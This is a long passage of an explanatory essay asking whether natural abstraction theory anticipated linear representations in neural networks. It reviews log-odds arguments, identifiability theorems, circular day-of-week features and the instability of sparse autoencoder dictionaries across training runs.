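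In this episode, Wentworth assumed that the parts of the world he was modelling influence one another through weighted sums. He made no assumption about how a trained network would store what it learned about them. He said the method could apply directly to a machine learning system, but only if linear approximations already worked very well for that system, and he called this hypothetical. The first success was therefore not an early prediction of linear features, and the later failure is not evidence against them.

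### Sums across the world and sums inside a network

After dropping the approximation, Wentworth pursued a conjecture that also involves sums. He suspected that, given the high-level facts about a system, the probability of its low-level state x has roughly this form:

log P(x | Θ) = U(Θ) · [g₁(x) + g₂(x) + … + gₙ(x)] + log h(x) − log Z(Θ)

Θ stands for the high-level variables, and each g depends on only a few neighbouring low-level variables. The term h does not depend on Θ, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Wentworth expected to need a few extra terms for exceptions. In an ideal gas at a fixed temperature, each g is the energy of one molecule, so the sum is the total energy, and U depends on the temperature. This form already works very well in statistical mechanics, and he hoped to show that it holds for abstractions in general.

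If he had succeeded, the theory would have given a reason to expect abstractions to be sums of local contributions. He thought he had a proof in 2022, but it was wrong. By the time of the 2023 review, he thought there was an 80% chance that the conjecture itself was false as stated.

In April 2023, months before Bricken and colleagues published their dictionaries, Millidge wrote a post offering six possible reasons for networks to be nearly linear. The first was natural abstractions, on the grounds that most abstractions are linear "in some sense", but he added "why?" in brackets. Though sympathetic to the idea, he did not think the theory had supplied a derivation of linearity.

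A commenter working on natural abstractions suggested an explanation for why linearity captures them so well. If some high-level variables make well-separated chunks of a system independent, the probability of the whole is approximately the product of the probabilities of the chunks, so its logarithm is approximately a sum. Viewed as a function of the high-level variables, this logarithm contains everything the chunks reveal about them, so the system has a summary that adds up across chunks, as energy does in a gas. The commenter guessed that this was the main step in the explanation, but the approximation was very loose and the mathematics was "not yet ready for prime time".

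Even a rigorous version of this argument would be missing a step. The energy of a litre of gas is the sum of the energies of its two halves, which involves one quantity and two parts of the world. The linear representation hypothesis concerns how one network represents several quantities, adding the direction for energy to the direction for volume to give the activation vector. A network could calculate the total energy by adding the halves and then store the answer as an angle. The argument may explain why addition is useful to a network that models the world, and so partly explain linear features. But the commenter was trying to explain a regularity that people had already observed.

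### Promised and performed experiments

In April 2021, Wentworth promised three kinds of experiment. The first would simulate a realistic system at a low level and check whether a small summary held all the information relevant to distant parts of the system. The second would check whether such summaries matched concepts people recognise. The third would train a predictor or an agent in a simulated environment whose abstractions were already known, then look for those abstractions inside the trained predictor or agent. In September 2021, he felt "very close" to a program that could take in a simulation and return its natural abstractions. The first two kinds of experiment required such a program.

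In his 2022 update, Wentworth wrote that he had hoped to have efficient algorithms by the middle of that year, but that this "basically didn't happen". The table lists the main experiments he is known to have tried.

| Period | Experiment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Summaries of distant regions in a linear network of 50,000 variables | Small summaries, nearly the same from different vantage points |
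| By late 2022 | Natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid (also tried by Jeffery Andrade) | Basically did not work |
| By late 2022 | "Local" natural abstractions in a network that generates images | Worked quite well, but Wentworth had not written it up |
| Late 2023 to early 2024 | An image editor based on natural latents, with David Lorell | Did not work very well |

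None of these is the third kind of experiment, which would have tested convergence most directly. The two that examined trained networks gave mixed results, and the more successful one was unpublished, so other researchers could not check it.

The 2023 reviewers found it worrying that there had been no major empirical test nearly two years after the announcement, although Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly empirical and had developed the theory to test it. On three occasions in 2021, he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. The reviewers accepted that some experiments need theory first. But they thought interpretability researchers were already making progress on universality without the theory, and they were unsure whether abstraction theorists were much closer to a major test than two years earlier.

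Wentworth replied that he had run some relatively simple checks the previous summer on networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. These may be the same work as the successful image experiment. He said he ran experiments when they helped him find the right answers, not to produce an impressive proof for other people. He said he had a lot of evidence for a rough version of natural abstraction, some of which he could not easily show to others. For the details he had not settled, it was hard to tell whether an experiment was measuring the right thing.

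This is a sensible way to run early research, because an experiment based on the wrong definition can fail even when the underlying idea is right, or succeed for unrelated reasons. But it leaves outsiders with very little evidence for judging the theory. Private evidence may justify Wentworth's own confidence, but it cannot serve as a public record of predictions that later findings confirmed.

The reviewers sketched a test that would have produced such a record. A researcher would train a model of the probability of each MNIST image, then search for the smallest variable that makes the pixels independent of one another. If the theory is on the right track, this variable should contain roughly which digit the image shows and the handwriting style. In a second version, she would repeatedly redraw an image one pixel at a time, using the model's probabilities given all the other pixels. After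 many rounds, the digit and some of its style should remain while the accidental details disappear.

They saw serious practical difficulties, including, again, encoding. The procedure does not force the variable into a readable form, so the experiment might find the right information in a format nobody could interpret. A researcher would then struggle to distinguish this result from a failure of the theory.

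### What the theory still left open in 2025

More than two years after agreeing that the theory lacked an account of encoding, Wentworth still listed the problem as unsolved. In the end-of-2025 update to *The Plan*, he wrote that natural latents reveal a lot about what information has to be passed around but "a lot less about how to represent it". He expected that one of the next problems would be working out which representations are natural. He still thought natural latents were a major foothold, arguably the only rigorous one so far.

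The update describes two approaches. In the first, researchers start from the physical world and study which properties of a system make a particular summary the right one. For example, chaos makes energy the right summary of a gas. This approach had been the main focus for several years, and most of the theorems come from it. In the second, researchers start from minds. They would train networks with different designs on data from real physical systems, preferably images or video, work out what each network represents and in what format, and check whether the networks converge on both. Wentworth called this approach "much more wide open" and said he and his collaborators understood it less well.

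Wentworth did name some tools for it. One is singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models such as neural networks, which he thought correctly described what it means for a network to have learned something. Another is the commutative diagram, which expresses the requirement that two routes lead to the same result. For example, simulating a gas for a minute and then summarising it should give the same answer as summarising it first and predicting from the summary. He wrote that commutative diagrams, applied to neural networks, have some surprising approximate solutions, including sparse activations. This may eventually connect the theory to the sparse dictionaries, but he added that none of these tools addressed the core of the problem.

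The discovery of linear features belongs to the study of trained networks. At the end of 2025, the theory's main developer described this half of the subject as wide open, which would not be the case if the theory had predicted the discovery.

### Convergence, but not linearity

A defender can reply that nobody made the claim being criticised. Wentworth predicted that different minds would converge on the same concepts, but never that they would store those concepts as directions. His published work fits this defence. The 2023 version of *The Plan* lists directions in activation space, along with neurons and low-rank parts of weight matrices, as units researchers had picked because they were simple to measure. Wentworth thought some choices were probably better than others, but that people have to discover a network's natural units rather than choose them.

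This defence needs qualifying, because Wentworth did expect a "simple embedding" in 2020, which is a claim about encoding. Linear features should therefore have surprised him less than they surprised someone who expected concepts to be hopelessly scattered. But he was informally forecasting that concepts would be readable, and a concept encoded in a single neuron would have fit that forecast as well as one encoded as a direction.

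If the theory does not predict whether features are linear, its supporters cannot count the linearity of the findings as a success. They can count only the convergence, but Olah and colleagues had also proposed in 2020 that different neural networks form similar features. Finding the same feature in two networks therefore supports both proposals. Wentworth's proposal also covers minds that are not neural networks and offers an explanation based on which information survives at a distance, but finding a shared direction does not test either of these additions.

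The defence also implies that the theory could have succeeded without linear features. If networks had all stored temperature around a circle, they would have converged just as strongly, although researchers using linear probes would have found the convergence harder to detect.

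## Other explanations of linear representations

Several accounts try to explain why networks store concepts as directions, and none of them involves natural abstractions. If one of them is right, linear features would have appeared whether or not the concepts were natural.

### What the output layer requires

A language model reads a stretch of text, called the context, and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its last layer turns the context x into an activation vector h(x). The model also holds a learned vector u for each token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the matching coordinates of u and h(x) and adding the results gives the token's score, or logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

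p(a | x) = exp(u_a · h(x)) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the same for every token, so it cancels when one token's probability is divided by another's. Taking the natural logarithm leaves

log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = (u_a − u_b) · h(x)

The left side is the log-odds of token a against token b. The right side is a weighted sum of the activations h(x), and the weights do not depend on the context. The log-odds between any two tokens are therefore linear in h(x), however complicated the computation that produced h(x).

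Suppose a concept shifts some log-odds by a fixed amount. For example, putting a sentence in the past tense might add 2 to the log-odds of "was" against "is" in every context, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The activations must then move the same distance along the direction u_was − u_is every time, but their movement at right angles to it is unconstrained.

In two dimensions, a second pair of tokens removes this freedom. Suppose u_was − u_is is (2, 1), u_went − u_goes is (1, 1), and the past tense adds 2 to the first log-odds and 1.5 to the second. If the activations change by (p, q), then 2p + q = 2 and p + q = 1.5, so the change must be (0.5, 1).

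| Sentence | h in the present | h in the past | Log-odds of "was" against "is" | Log-odds of "went" against "goes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a shop | (0, −1) | (0.5, 0) | from −1 to 1 | from −1 to 0.5 |
| About a river | (−1, 0.5) | (−0.5, 1.5) | from −1.5 to 0.5 | from −0.5 to 1 |

The two sentences have different starting vectors, but changing either to the past tense adds (0.5, 1). The model therefore has a direction for the past tense. With 512 dimensions, 512 independent pairs of tokens would determine the direction in the same way.

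The argument depends on the shift being fixed. If the past tense added 2 to the log-odds in news reports and 3 in novels, the activations would have to move by different amounts, and possibly in different directions. Linearity in the last layer therefore reflects a regularity in the text. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) states this regularity exactly for the token vectors. The difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest" if and only if, in every context, the log-odds within one pair are the same multiple of the log-odds within the other. (This ignores any part of the vectors that has no effect on the predictions.) The tokens don't have to mean anything, so four random strings of letters and digits could satisfy the condition too. *All or None* suggests that meaningful words satisfy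 it because of regularities in the text people write.

### Word vectors, softmax and gradient descent

The log-odds equation constrains a model that has already learned the right odds, whereas other accounts start from a theory of how text is generated. To explain word-vector analogies such as "king" and "queen", Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2016) assumed a hidden vector that drifts slowly over the surface of a sphere as the topic of a text changes. The more closely a word's vector lines up with the hidden one, the more likely the word is, and the word vectors point fairly evenly in all directions. Under these assumptions, ratios between the probabilities of words turn into differences between their vectors. But assuming that a word's log-probability depends on an inner product already builds in much of the linearity the theory is supposed to explain. Several later accounts of word vectors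 drop the drifting topic and assume directly that certain probability ratios match.

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of explanation to language models. They assume that yes-or-no concepts underlie the text, and that each combination of answers has its own token. A context settles some of the concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the person is royal, but the person's sex stays open until the next word, "king" or "queen".

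Jiang and colleagues' first theorem is a version of the log-odds argument. If the model has learned that the odds for a concept are the same in every context that doesn't determine the concept, then all pairs of tokens that differ only in that concept are separated by parallel vectors, at least within the part of the space that those contexts span. The condition holds when the concepts are statistically independent. Jiang and colleagues accept that this condition is too strict for real language, and their main contribution is a second explanation that does not need it.

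The second explanation concerns contexts that do determine the concept. Once a text has established that the ruler is a woman, "king" should have a probability of zero. Softmax can't produce a zero, so training keeps pushing the score for "king" further below the score for "queen". Training uses gradient descent, which changes the model in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In problems of this kind, gradient descent is known to converge on the direction that separates the two sorts of context by the widest margin. Every pair of tokens that differ only in sex poses the same separation problem, so the differences between their vectors end up pointing the same way. The proof covers only a simplified part of the training problem, with the context vectors held fixed. A further theorem lets these vectors change too, but assumes that all the vectors start out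 equally long and at right angles to each other.

Jiang and colleagues then tested the idea on artificial data. They generated random dependencies among three to seven concepts, with random probabilities, and trained models to predict hidden concepts. The vectors for each concept were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97 in every case (1 means that vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are at right angles). Linearity also persisted when the models saw only some of the possible contexts, and to a reasonable degree when they had fewer dimensions than concepts. In LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, the average difference between French and Spanish versions of a sentence aligned better with the difference between matching French and Spanish tokens than with unrelated concepts, but the cosine similarities were much lower than in the simulations.

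The simulations count against treating linearity as a sign of natural abstraction. Each concept had a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 given the concepts it depended on, so a person who knew all of those concepts would still guess the concept wrong at least 30% of the time. The concepts were barely redundant, far less so than the temperature of a gas, but the models still represented them linearly.

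### Networks that make the same predictions

The log-odds equation also gives a reason for different networks to resemble one another. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered two networks that give exactly the same probability to every token in every context. Their log-odds must also agree, so

(u_a − u_b) · h(x) = (u′_a − u′_b) · h′(x)

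where the primes mark the second network. Writing this equation for as many independent pairs of tokens as there are dimensions, and solving the whole set, gives h(x) = A h′(x). The matrix A is the same for every context. One network's last layer is therefore a rotated, stretched or skewed copy of the other's, whatever the earlier layers look like. This result is called linear identifiability.

The proof requires a vocabulary whose vectors point in enough different directions. A layer with n dimensions needs at least n + 1 tokens, a requirement that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, easily meets with about 50,000 tokens and at most thousands of dimensions. Roeder and colleagues also reported that trained networks come closer to being linear copies of one another with more data, larger networks and longer training.

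The past-tense example shows how two such networks can differ. If we double the second coordinate of every activation vector in the table's model and halve the second coordinate of every token vector, the scores and predictions don't change. The shift for the past tense goes from (0.5, 1) to (0.5, 2), but it is still identical in every sentence.

This weakens one argument for abstraction theory. If two networks predicted text identically, their last layers would have to be related by a linear map, however natural or unnatural their concepts were. But the theorem does not explain why any concept has a direction. A linear map turns a straight line into another straight line and a circle into an ellipse, so two networks that stored temperature around a loop would satisfy the theorem as well as two that stored it along a line. Marconato and colleagues make this precise by showing that, under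 suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all the networks that make a given set of predictions or in none of them. They do not derive which of the two is true from the agreement in predictions.

They also extended the result to networks with different numbers of dimensions. In that case, the linear map connects only the parts of the activations that affect the predictions, and the remaining parts can be distorted in any way. A direction found in the remaining parts may not exist in the other network.

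### When predictions are only nearly equal

No two separately trained networks make exactly the same predictions. Marconato and colleagues point out that real networks may be unable to match the true probabilities of text, because they have a limited number of dimensions and because softmax gives every possible string a nonzero probability, even strings that never appear. The theorem is therefore useful in practice only if networks with nearly equal predictions have nearly matching activations.

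Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two networks can make predictions that are arbitrarily close even when no linear map brings their last layers close together. They measured closeness between predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which ordinary training is in effect meant to reduce.

This is because KL divergence gives almost no weight to unlikely outcomes. Suppose two image classifiers are practically certain that a picture shows a cat. The first gives "dog" a probability of one in a million and "spaceship" one in a billion, and the second reverses these probabilities. The KL divergence between them is about 0.000007, and no user would notice a difference. But the log-odds of "dog" against "spaceship" are 6.9 in the first and −6.9 in the second, and log-odds determine the geometry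 of the last layer.

Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of networks on this principle. As they increased the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. A standard measure of linear similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations are linear copies of each other, never rose above 0.001.

They constructed these pairs by hand, and the evidence from trained networks is weaker. They trained image classifiers with two-dimensional last layers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. In one run, trucks ended up between cars and ships, and in another they ended up between cars and horses. The two networks performed almost equally well, but their linear similarity was only 0.55. Their predictions were not close, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so this pair shows only that equally good networks can differ. In simpler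 artificial tasks, wider networks had more similar last layers, so the problem may shrink as networks grow.

The follow-up *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) found that if two networks' scores for all tokens are close, and not only their probabilities, then their last layers must be close to linear copies of each other. Any concept that a linear probe can read from one network can then be read approximately from the other.

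A small KL divergence guarantees that the scores are close only if no token's probability falls below some floor τ, and even then the guarantee is very weak. The average squared distance between the scores can be as large as 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the floor can't be higher than 1/50,000. Even with the floor that high, a divergence of 0.001 would allow a squared distance of about 23,000.

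Nielsen and colleagues also tested concepts that people recognise. They trained a "teacher" network on artificial pictures of birds, using labels for 33 classes and for 33 values of attributes such as crest colour. They then trained "students" to copy the teacher's class predictions. Students trained by reducing the KL divergence classified the birds at least as well as the teacher, but linear probes read the attributes from them with an accuracy only slightly above the 3% expected from guessing. Among students trained to match the teacher's scores, probe accuracy in the better group was within 17 percentage points of the teacher's.

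This loss is striking, but on the bird pictures, the students that matched scores were also closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so the two groups differed in more than how they treated unlikely outcomes. Also, the attributes were linear in the teacher because the researchers had trained it to represent them that way.

Linear identifiability therefore still holds when two networks' predictions are nearly equal under a strict measure, but not when they are nearly equal only under the measure that ordinary training reduces. This helps abstraction theory a little. If good prediction forced networks to match, a match would show only that both predicted well. Because it doesn't, any match between trained networks must be partly due to the data, the design of the networks or the way they learn, and natural abstractions could still be part of the explanation.

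These theorems also cover only the last layer. Researchers have found many directions in earlier layers, and Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability there as an open problem. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so a similar pressure toward linear representations may apply, but the log-odds equation holds only at the output.

### Training on many tasks

Neuroscientists have an explanation of linearity that does not depend on language or softmax. Johnston and Fusi (2021), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, asked how brains form representations that let them apply old knowledge to new cases. Their example is an animal learning about berries that vary in shape and colour. If its neural activity is a linear function of both, a rule that separates red from blue berries of one shape will also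 work for another shape. They call such a representation abstract. If each neuron instead responds to one combination of shape and colour, the animal has to learn the rule again for every shape.

Their experiment begins with a few hidden variables, which stand for properties such as shape and colour. A first network scrambles them. With five variables, its activity spreads over about 200 dimensions. The activity still contains all the information, but a rule learned on half of the stimuli transfers poorly to the rest. A second network receives this scrambled activity and learns many yes-or-no tasks at once. Each task is to determine which side of a random flat boundary in the space of hidden variables a stimulus is on. The training data include the correct answers but not the values of the variables.

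The network computes every answer from a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before its output. That layer must therefore arrange the stimuli so that every task has a flat boundary that separates them correctly. When there are enough boundaries at different angles, copying the original variables is a simple way to do this.

A network could also solve all the tasks by placing the stimuli on the surface of a sphere. In the basic version, every boundary divides the stimuli into equal halves and so passes through the centre, which means the answers depend on a stimulus's direction from the centre but not on its distance. With a spherical representation, a yes-or-no classifier would transfer well to new stimuli, but a regression that predicts exact values would not. Johnston and Fusi therefore trained both on one half of the stimuli and tested them on the other half. The representations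 were more abstract than their mathematical analysis had guaranteed. Abstract representations also emerged when some tasks applied only to some stimuli, when the network performed one task at a time, and when most of the tasks had little to do with the hidden variables.

Predicting text seems rather similar to this experiment. The last layer has to use weighted sums to determine which token is more likely in each of tens of thousands of pairs.

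A supporter of abstraction theory could welcome this explanation. In Wentworth's account, a good summary of a system contains the information relevant to many distant things. Predicting each of those things is in effect a task, so a mind that predicts many of them would need the summary repeatedly. Abstraction theory could then explain why a few variables matter for so many tasks, while Johnston and Fusi's result could explain why a network represents those variables along straight lines.

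This explanation gives the theory of natural abstractions only limited support, because a variable's usefulness depends on the learner's tasks, while its redundancy is a property of the world. Johnston and Fusi chose the hidden variables first and built tasks from them. If they had built the tasks from the velocities of five atoms in a gas, which are not redundant, the same training should have produced directions for those velocities instead. Usefulness and redundancy coincide only for a learner whose tasks involve many different parts of the world. That may be roughly true of an animal that has to find food, avoid predators and move about. A language model's tasks come from what people choose to write, and many of them concern the conventions of language itself.

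### Days of the week on a circle

All these explanations make linearity likely under certain conditions, but there are exceptions. The best-known come from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, an MIT study that searched language models for features that need more than one dimension. It excluded any feature that splits into independent parts, as a location splits into latitude and longitude, and any that is a set of alternatives that never occur together, such as dog breeds. In GPT-2 and the larger Mistral 7B, it found the days of the week arranged in order around one circle and the months of the year around another.

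A circle suits a quantity that repeats in a cycle, such as the day of the week. If the days are numbered along a line from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, two days after Saturday is day 8, which does not exist. On a circle, each day is a turn of about 51 degrees, and two turns from Saturday lead to Monday.

To find out whether models use the circles, the researchers set them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly, and Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but did about as well as guessing on both, so having a circle does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

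They then intervened on the two models that could do the task. They located the circle in the activations for the day named in the question, moved the point for that day to the position of another day, and replaced the rest of the activations with their average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the entire layer with activations from a question about that day. In Mistral 7B, they also moved the point to positions on and off the circle, and the answers indicated that the point's angle represents the day. Activations for times between two days also fell between those days, with "very late on Monday" lying towards Tuesday.

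This is good causal evidence against the claim that every feature is a single direction, but it does not show that multi-dimensional features are common. The researchers looked at 1,000 candidate groups of dictionary entries in GPT-2 and could not tell why so few were interpretable multi-dimensional features. Such features might be rare, they might need more than two dimensions, or the search might have missed them.

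Whether the circles refute linearity depends on how linearity is defined. A note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) separates two claims that his team had not previously distinguished. The first is that each feature has a single dimension, and the second is that features behave linearly, so that their vectors add together and grow longer as the features get stronger. A circle violates the first claim but can satisfy the second, which Olah considers much deeper. If the second claim were false, he writes, interpretability researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board". The MIT researchers agree that their circles are linear in the second sense, since each lies within a small flat subspace.

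The circles also show that a successful linear probe doesn't prove that a feature has its own separate direction. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius one and scored by how far they extend towards Tuesday, Tuesday scores 1, Monday and Wednesday score 0.62, and the other days score below zero. A linear probe with a threshold of 0.8 would identify Tuesday perfectly, and other probes could do the same for each of the other days. A researcher who used only probes might conclude that the model has seven separate directions and miss the circle it uses to count.

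Other cases vary in how far they depart from linearity. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. That is still compatible with Olah's second claim, but a 2024 result from Róbert Csordás and colleagues is harder to reconcile with it. They trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to repeat a list of tokens, and found that the networks encoded each token's position in the size of its vector instead of its direction. The networks were small and the task was artificial, but they learned a non-linear format without being explicitly trained to.

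### The choice of concepts

The models put both months and days of the week on a circle, apparently because both wrap around. Months follow the seasons, which come from the Earth's orbit, while the seven-day week is a human convention. By the argument from the output layer, an arbitrary convention can also get a linear direction as easily as a natural kind can. For example, the word for "table" is feminine in French and masculine in German, so the difference can't come from anything about tables. A model of French still has to choose between "la" and "le", and if gender shifts the log-odds by a steady amount, the argument gives it a direction just as it does for the past tense.

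Linearity alone is therefore little evidence for or against the theory of natural abstractions. The log-odds argument, the effect of gradient descent and training on many tasks together explain well why representations are linear, at least near the output, and they apply to any concept that the data or the tasks use consistently. Someone who rejects natural abstractions entirely can accept all three explanations and also expect linear representations.

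But each of these accounts takes the concepts as given. Jiang and colleagues begin with a list of concepts behind the text, Johnston and Fusi choose the hidden variables themselves, and identifiability theorems compare networks whose predictions already agree. None of them explains why text or images contain regularities that match "tree" or "temperature" rather than some other way of dividing up the world. These regularities may exist because the physical world has a few good summaries, as abstraction theory claims, or because the people who wrote the text and labelled the images already shared these concepts, and linear representations would look the same in either case.

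## What sparse dictionaries show about discrete concepts

Unlike a linear probe, an SAE returns a list of directions that nobody specified in advance. Abstraction theory claims that the world's good summaries form a definite list, so an SAE might recover part of that list.

### The claim that concepts are discrete

If natural abstractions are roughly discrete, minds should not track blends of a gear's velocity ω and temperature T, such as ω^α T^β. Taking the logarithm of a blend gives

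log(ω^α T^β) = α log ω + β log T

If a network stored log ω and log T along two directions, every blend of the two quantities would correspond to another direction in the same plane. The discreteness claim implies that, of all these directions, the network uses only the original two.

In a comment on his own work, Wentworth wrote that no natural abstraction lies arbitrarily close to another, so pointing roughly at one is enough to identify it. People on a tropical island may never form the concept of snow, but any two people who have the concept have the same one. They may define the word differently, and one may distinguish more kinds of snow, but he expects each finer kind to be just as definite. The 2023 reviewers allowed for a little ambiguity, since minds with different goals and surroundings may do best with slightly different summaries. They took the claim to be that this ambiguity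 is too small for neighbouring abstractions to blend into each other.

Wentworth's main argument for discreteness is that it would explain how people learn words such as "cup" from so few examples. Such fast learning is better evidence that learners consider only a few candidate meanings than that gaps separate those meanings. Suppose someone learning the word "tall" knows that the cutoff lies between 150 and 200 centimetres. Five yes-or-no answers that each halve the range would narrow it to about 1.6 centimetres, which is precise enough for conversation even though heights form a continuum. The argument would support discreteness only if people agreed on a word's meaning more precisely than their examples could have taught them.

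Discreteness matters for alignment because people want to direct an AI system toward one concept and be sure which one they have chosen. Alignment researcher Charlie Steiner has speculated that there may be too many very similar natural abstractions for them to be useful. If a system had a hundred near-copies of "human welfare", an instruction about welfare would not specify which one it should act on.

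The theory's mathematics offers some support for the claim. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth writes that the conditions for natural latents can to some extent single out one way of dividing a summary into parts. The method is to look for parts that are themselves natural latents over different pieces of the system. For example, it would describe an electronic circuit as separate wires and transistors. This is a reason to expect discrete structure in the world, and SAEs might show whether networks have it too.

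### The dictionaries of 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues published their dictionaries in 2023 and conjectured that a large enough dictionary might identify a network's "true features", according to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025). Some early results were encouraging. Dictionaries of different sizes contained similar entries, with directions that formed tight clusters. But some entries in a small dictionary split into several in a larger one. A single entry for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, became three, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

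The network in that work had only one layer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. Many entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

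| Entries in the dictionary | Share never active in the sample | Entries in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

Many of the entries looked like concepts. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, including in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, so it seemed to represent transport links in general. Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well about 1,000 activations of each of four entries fit the entry's proposed interpretation. The strongest activations all fit well.

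Templeton and colleagues picked these four entries because they were easy to interpret, so they were not typical. Their weaker activations also matched the concepts less well. The Golden Gate Bridge entry activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, which might mean that the concept has no sharp boundary or only that the SAE separated it imperfectly. It was also harder to measure whether an entry is active every time its concept appears.

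These results show that language models contain many variables that people can name, but not that those variables form a fixed set. The number of dictionary entries in use rose more than tenfold as the dictionary grew. If the model held a fixed set of concepts, that number should eventually level off, but even the largest of these dictionaries may have been too small for that to happen.

### What the method produces by itself

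Some of the apparent discreteness comes from the way researchers train SAEs. When the dictionary's directions have length one, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector x, and each f is the strength of an entry. The researcher chooses λ, the penalty per unit of strength, and also the number of entries. No part of the formula depends on whether the activations contain separate concepts.

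Suppose a network stores the time of day as an angle θ, with activations (cos θ, sin θ), and all times are equally common. The network represents one continuous quantity, with no discrete categories. For an SAE with eight dictionary entries, the best arrangement would space them evenly around the circle. The SAE could reconstruct a point that coincides with an entry using that entry at strength 1, but a point midway between two entries would need both, with strengths adding up to more than 1.

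| Entries | Angle between neighbours | Total strength needed midway between two entries |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.41 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.08 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.02 |

Adding entries always reduces the penalty, so training would tend to use as many as the researcher allowed. With eight entries, each would respond most strongly around a particular time, such as 3 a.m. or 6 a.m., and a person could easily name it. Turning all eight directions by ten degrees would leave the average loss unchanged, so another training run could return a different list.

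The gear is difficult for a different reason. The sparsity penalty can separate features that are usually absent, but a gear always has a temperature. If log ω and log T are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, the data are distributed the same way in every direction in their plane, so the penalty doesn't favor velocity and temperature over two blends of them. An SAE could therefore miss the distinction in the theory's own example even if the network represented velocity and temperature separately.

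A list of interpretable directions is therefore weak evidence of discrete concepts. The evidence would be much stronger if different training runs produced the same list, if the list stopped changing as the dictionary grew, and if untrained networks did not produce a similar one. Researchers have tested all three conditions.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Their main experiment used one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They gave each SAE 32,768 entries and trained it on activations from the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

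The order of entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to match the two dictionaries' entries one to one, with the highest possible average similarity. They did this separately for the directions the encoder uses to detect features and those the decoder uses to rebuild the activations. They counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their entries. For dictionaries of about 131,000 entries trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

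The threshold is lenient, since a cosine similarity of 0.7 allows two directions to be about 46 degrees apart. In the time-of-day example, matched entries from two runs with eight entries each would differ by at most 22.5 degrees, so all of them would count as shared even though time of day is continuous. A high score would therefore not have proved that concepts are discrete. The low scores are more informative, because most entries failed to match even with a lenient threshold.

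Some of the entries without a partner were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could identify the relevant text quite accurately. This feature was missing from an SAE trained on the same data with a different random seed.

The result depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest entries for each input and set the rest to zero. SAEs with the penalty in the formula above overlapped more. Earlier studies had found that over 90% of entries in such dictionaries for GPT-2 were shared, although those dictionaries were smaller. Training for longer also increased the overlap, while enlarging the dictionary reduced it. Paulo and Belrose concluded that researchers should treat an SAE as a useful way to divide up the activations,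 not as a complete and universal list of the features a model uses.

### Larger dictionaries and composite entries

To study what changes as a dictionary grows, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and then moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. An entry that improved the reconstruction added information the smaller dictionary had lacked, while one that made it worse repeated information the smaller dictionary already represented in another form.

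Of the 1,536 entries in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary with 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary reconstructed activations especially poorly where that phrase appeared. As the dictionaries grew from 768 to 98,304 entries, the average squared reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. Each doubling reduced the error by less than the one before, but the error was still falling at the last doubling.

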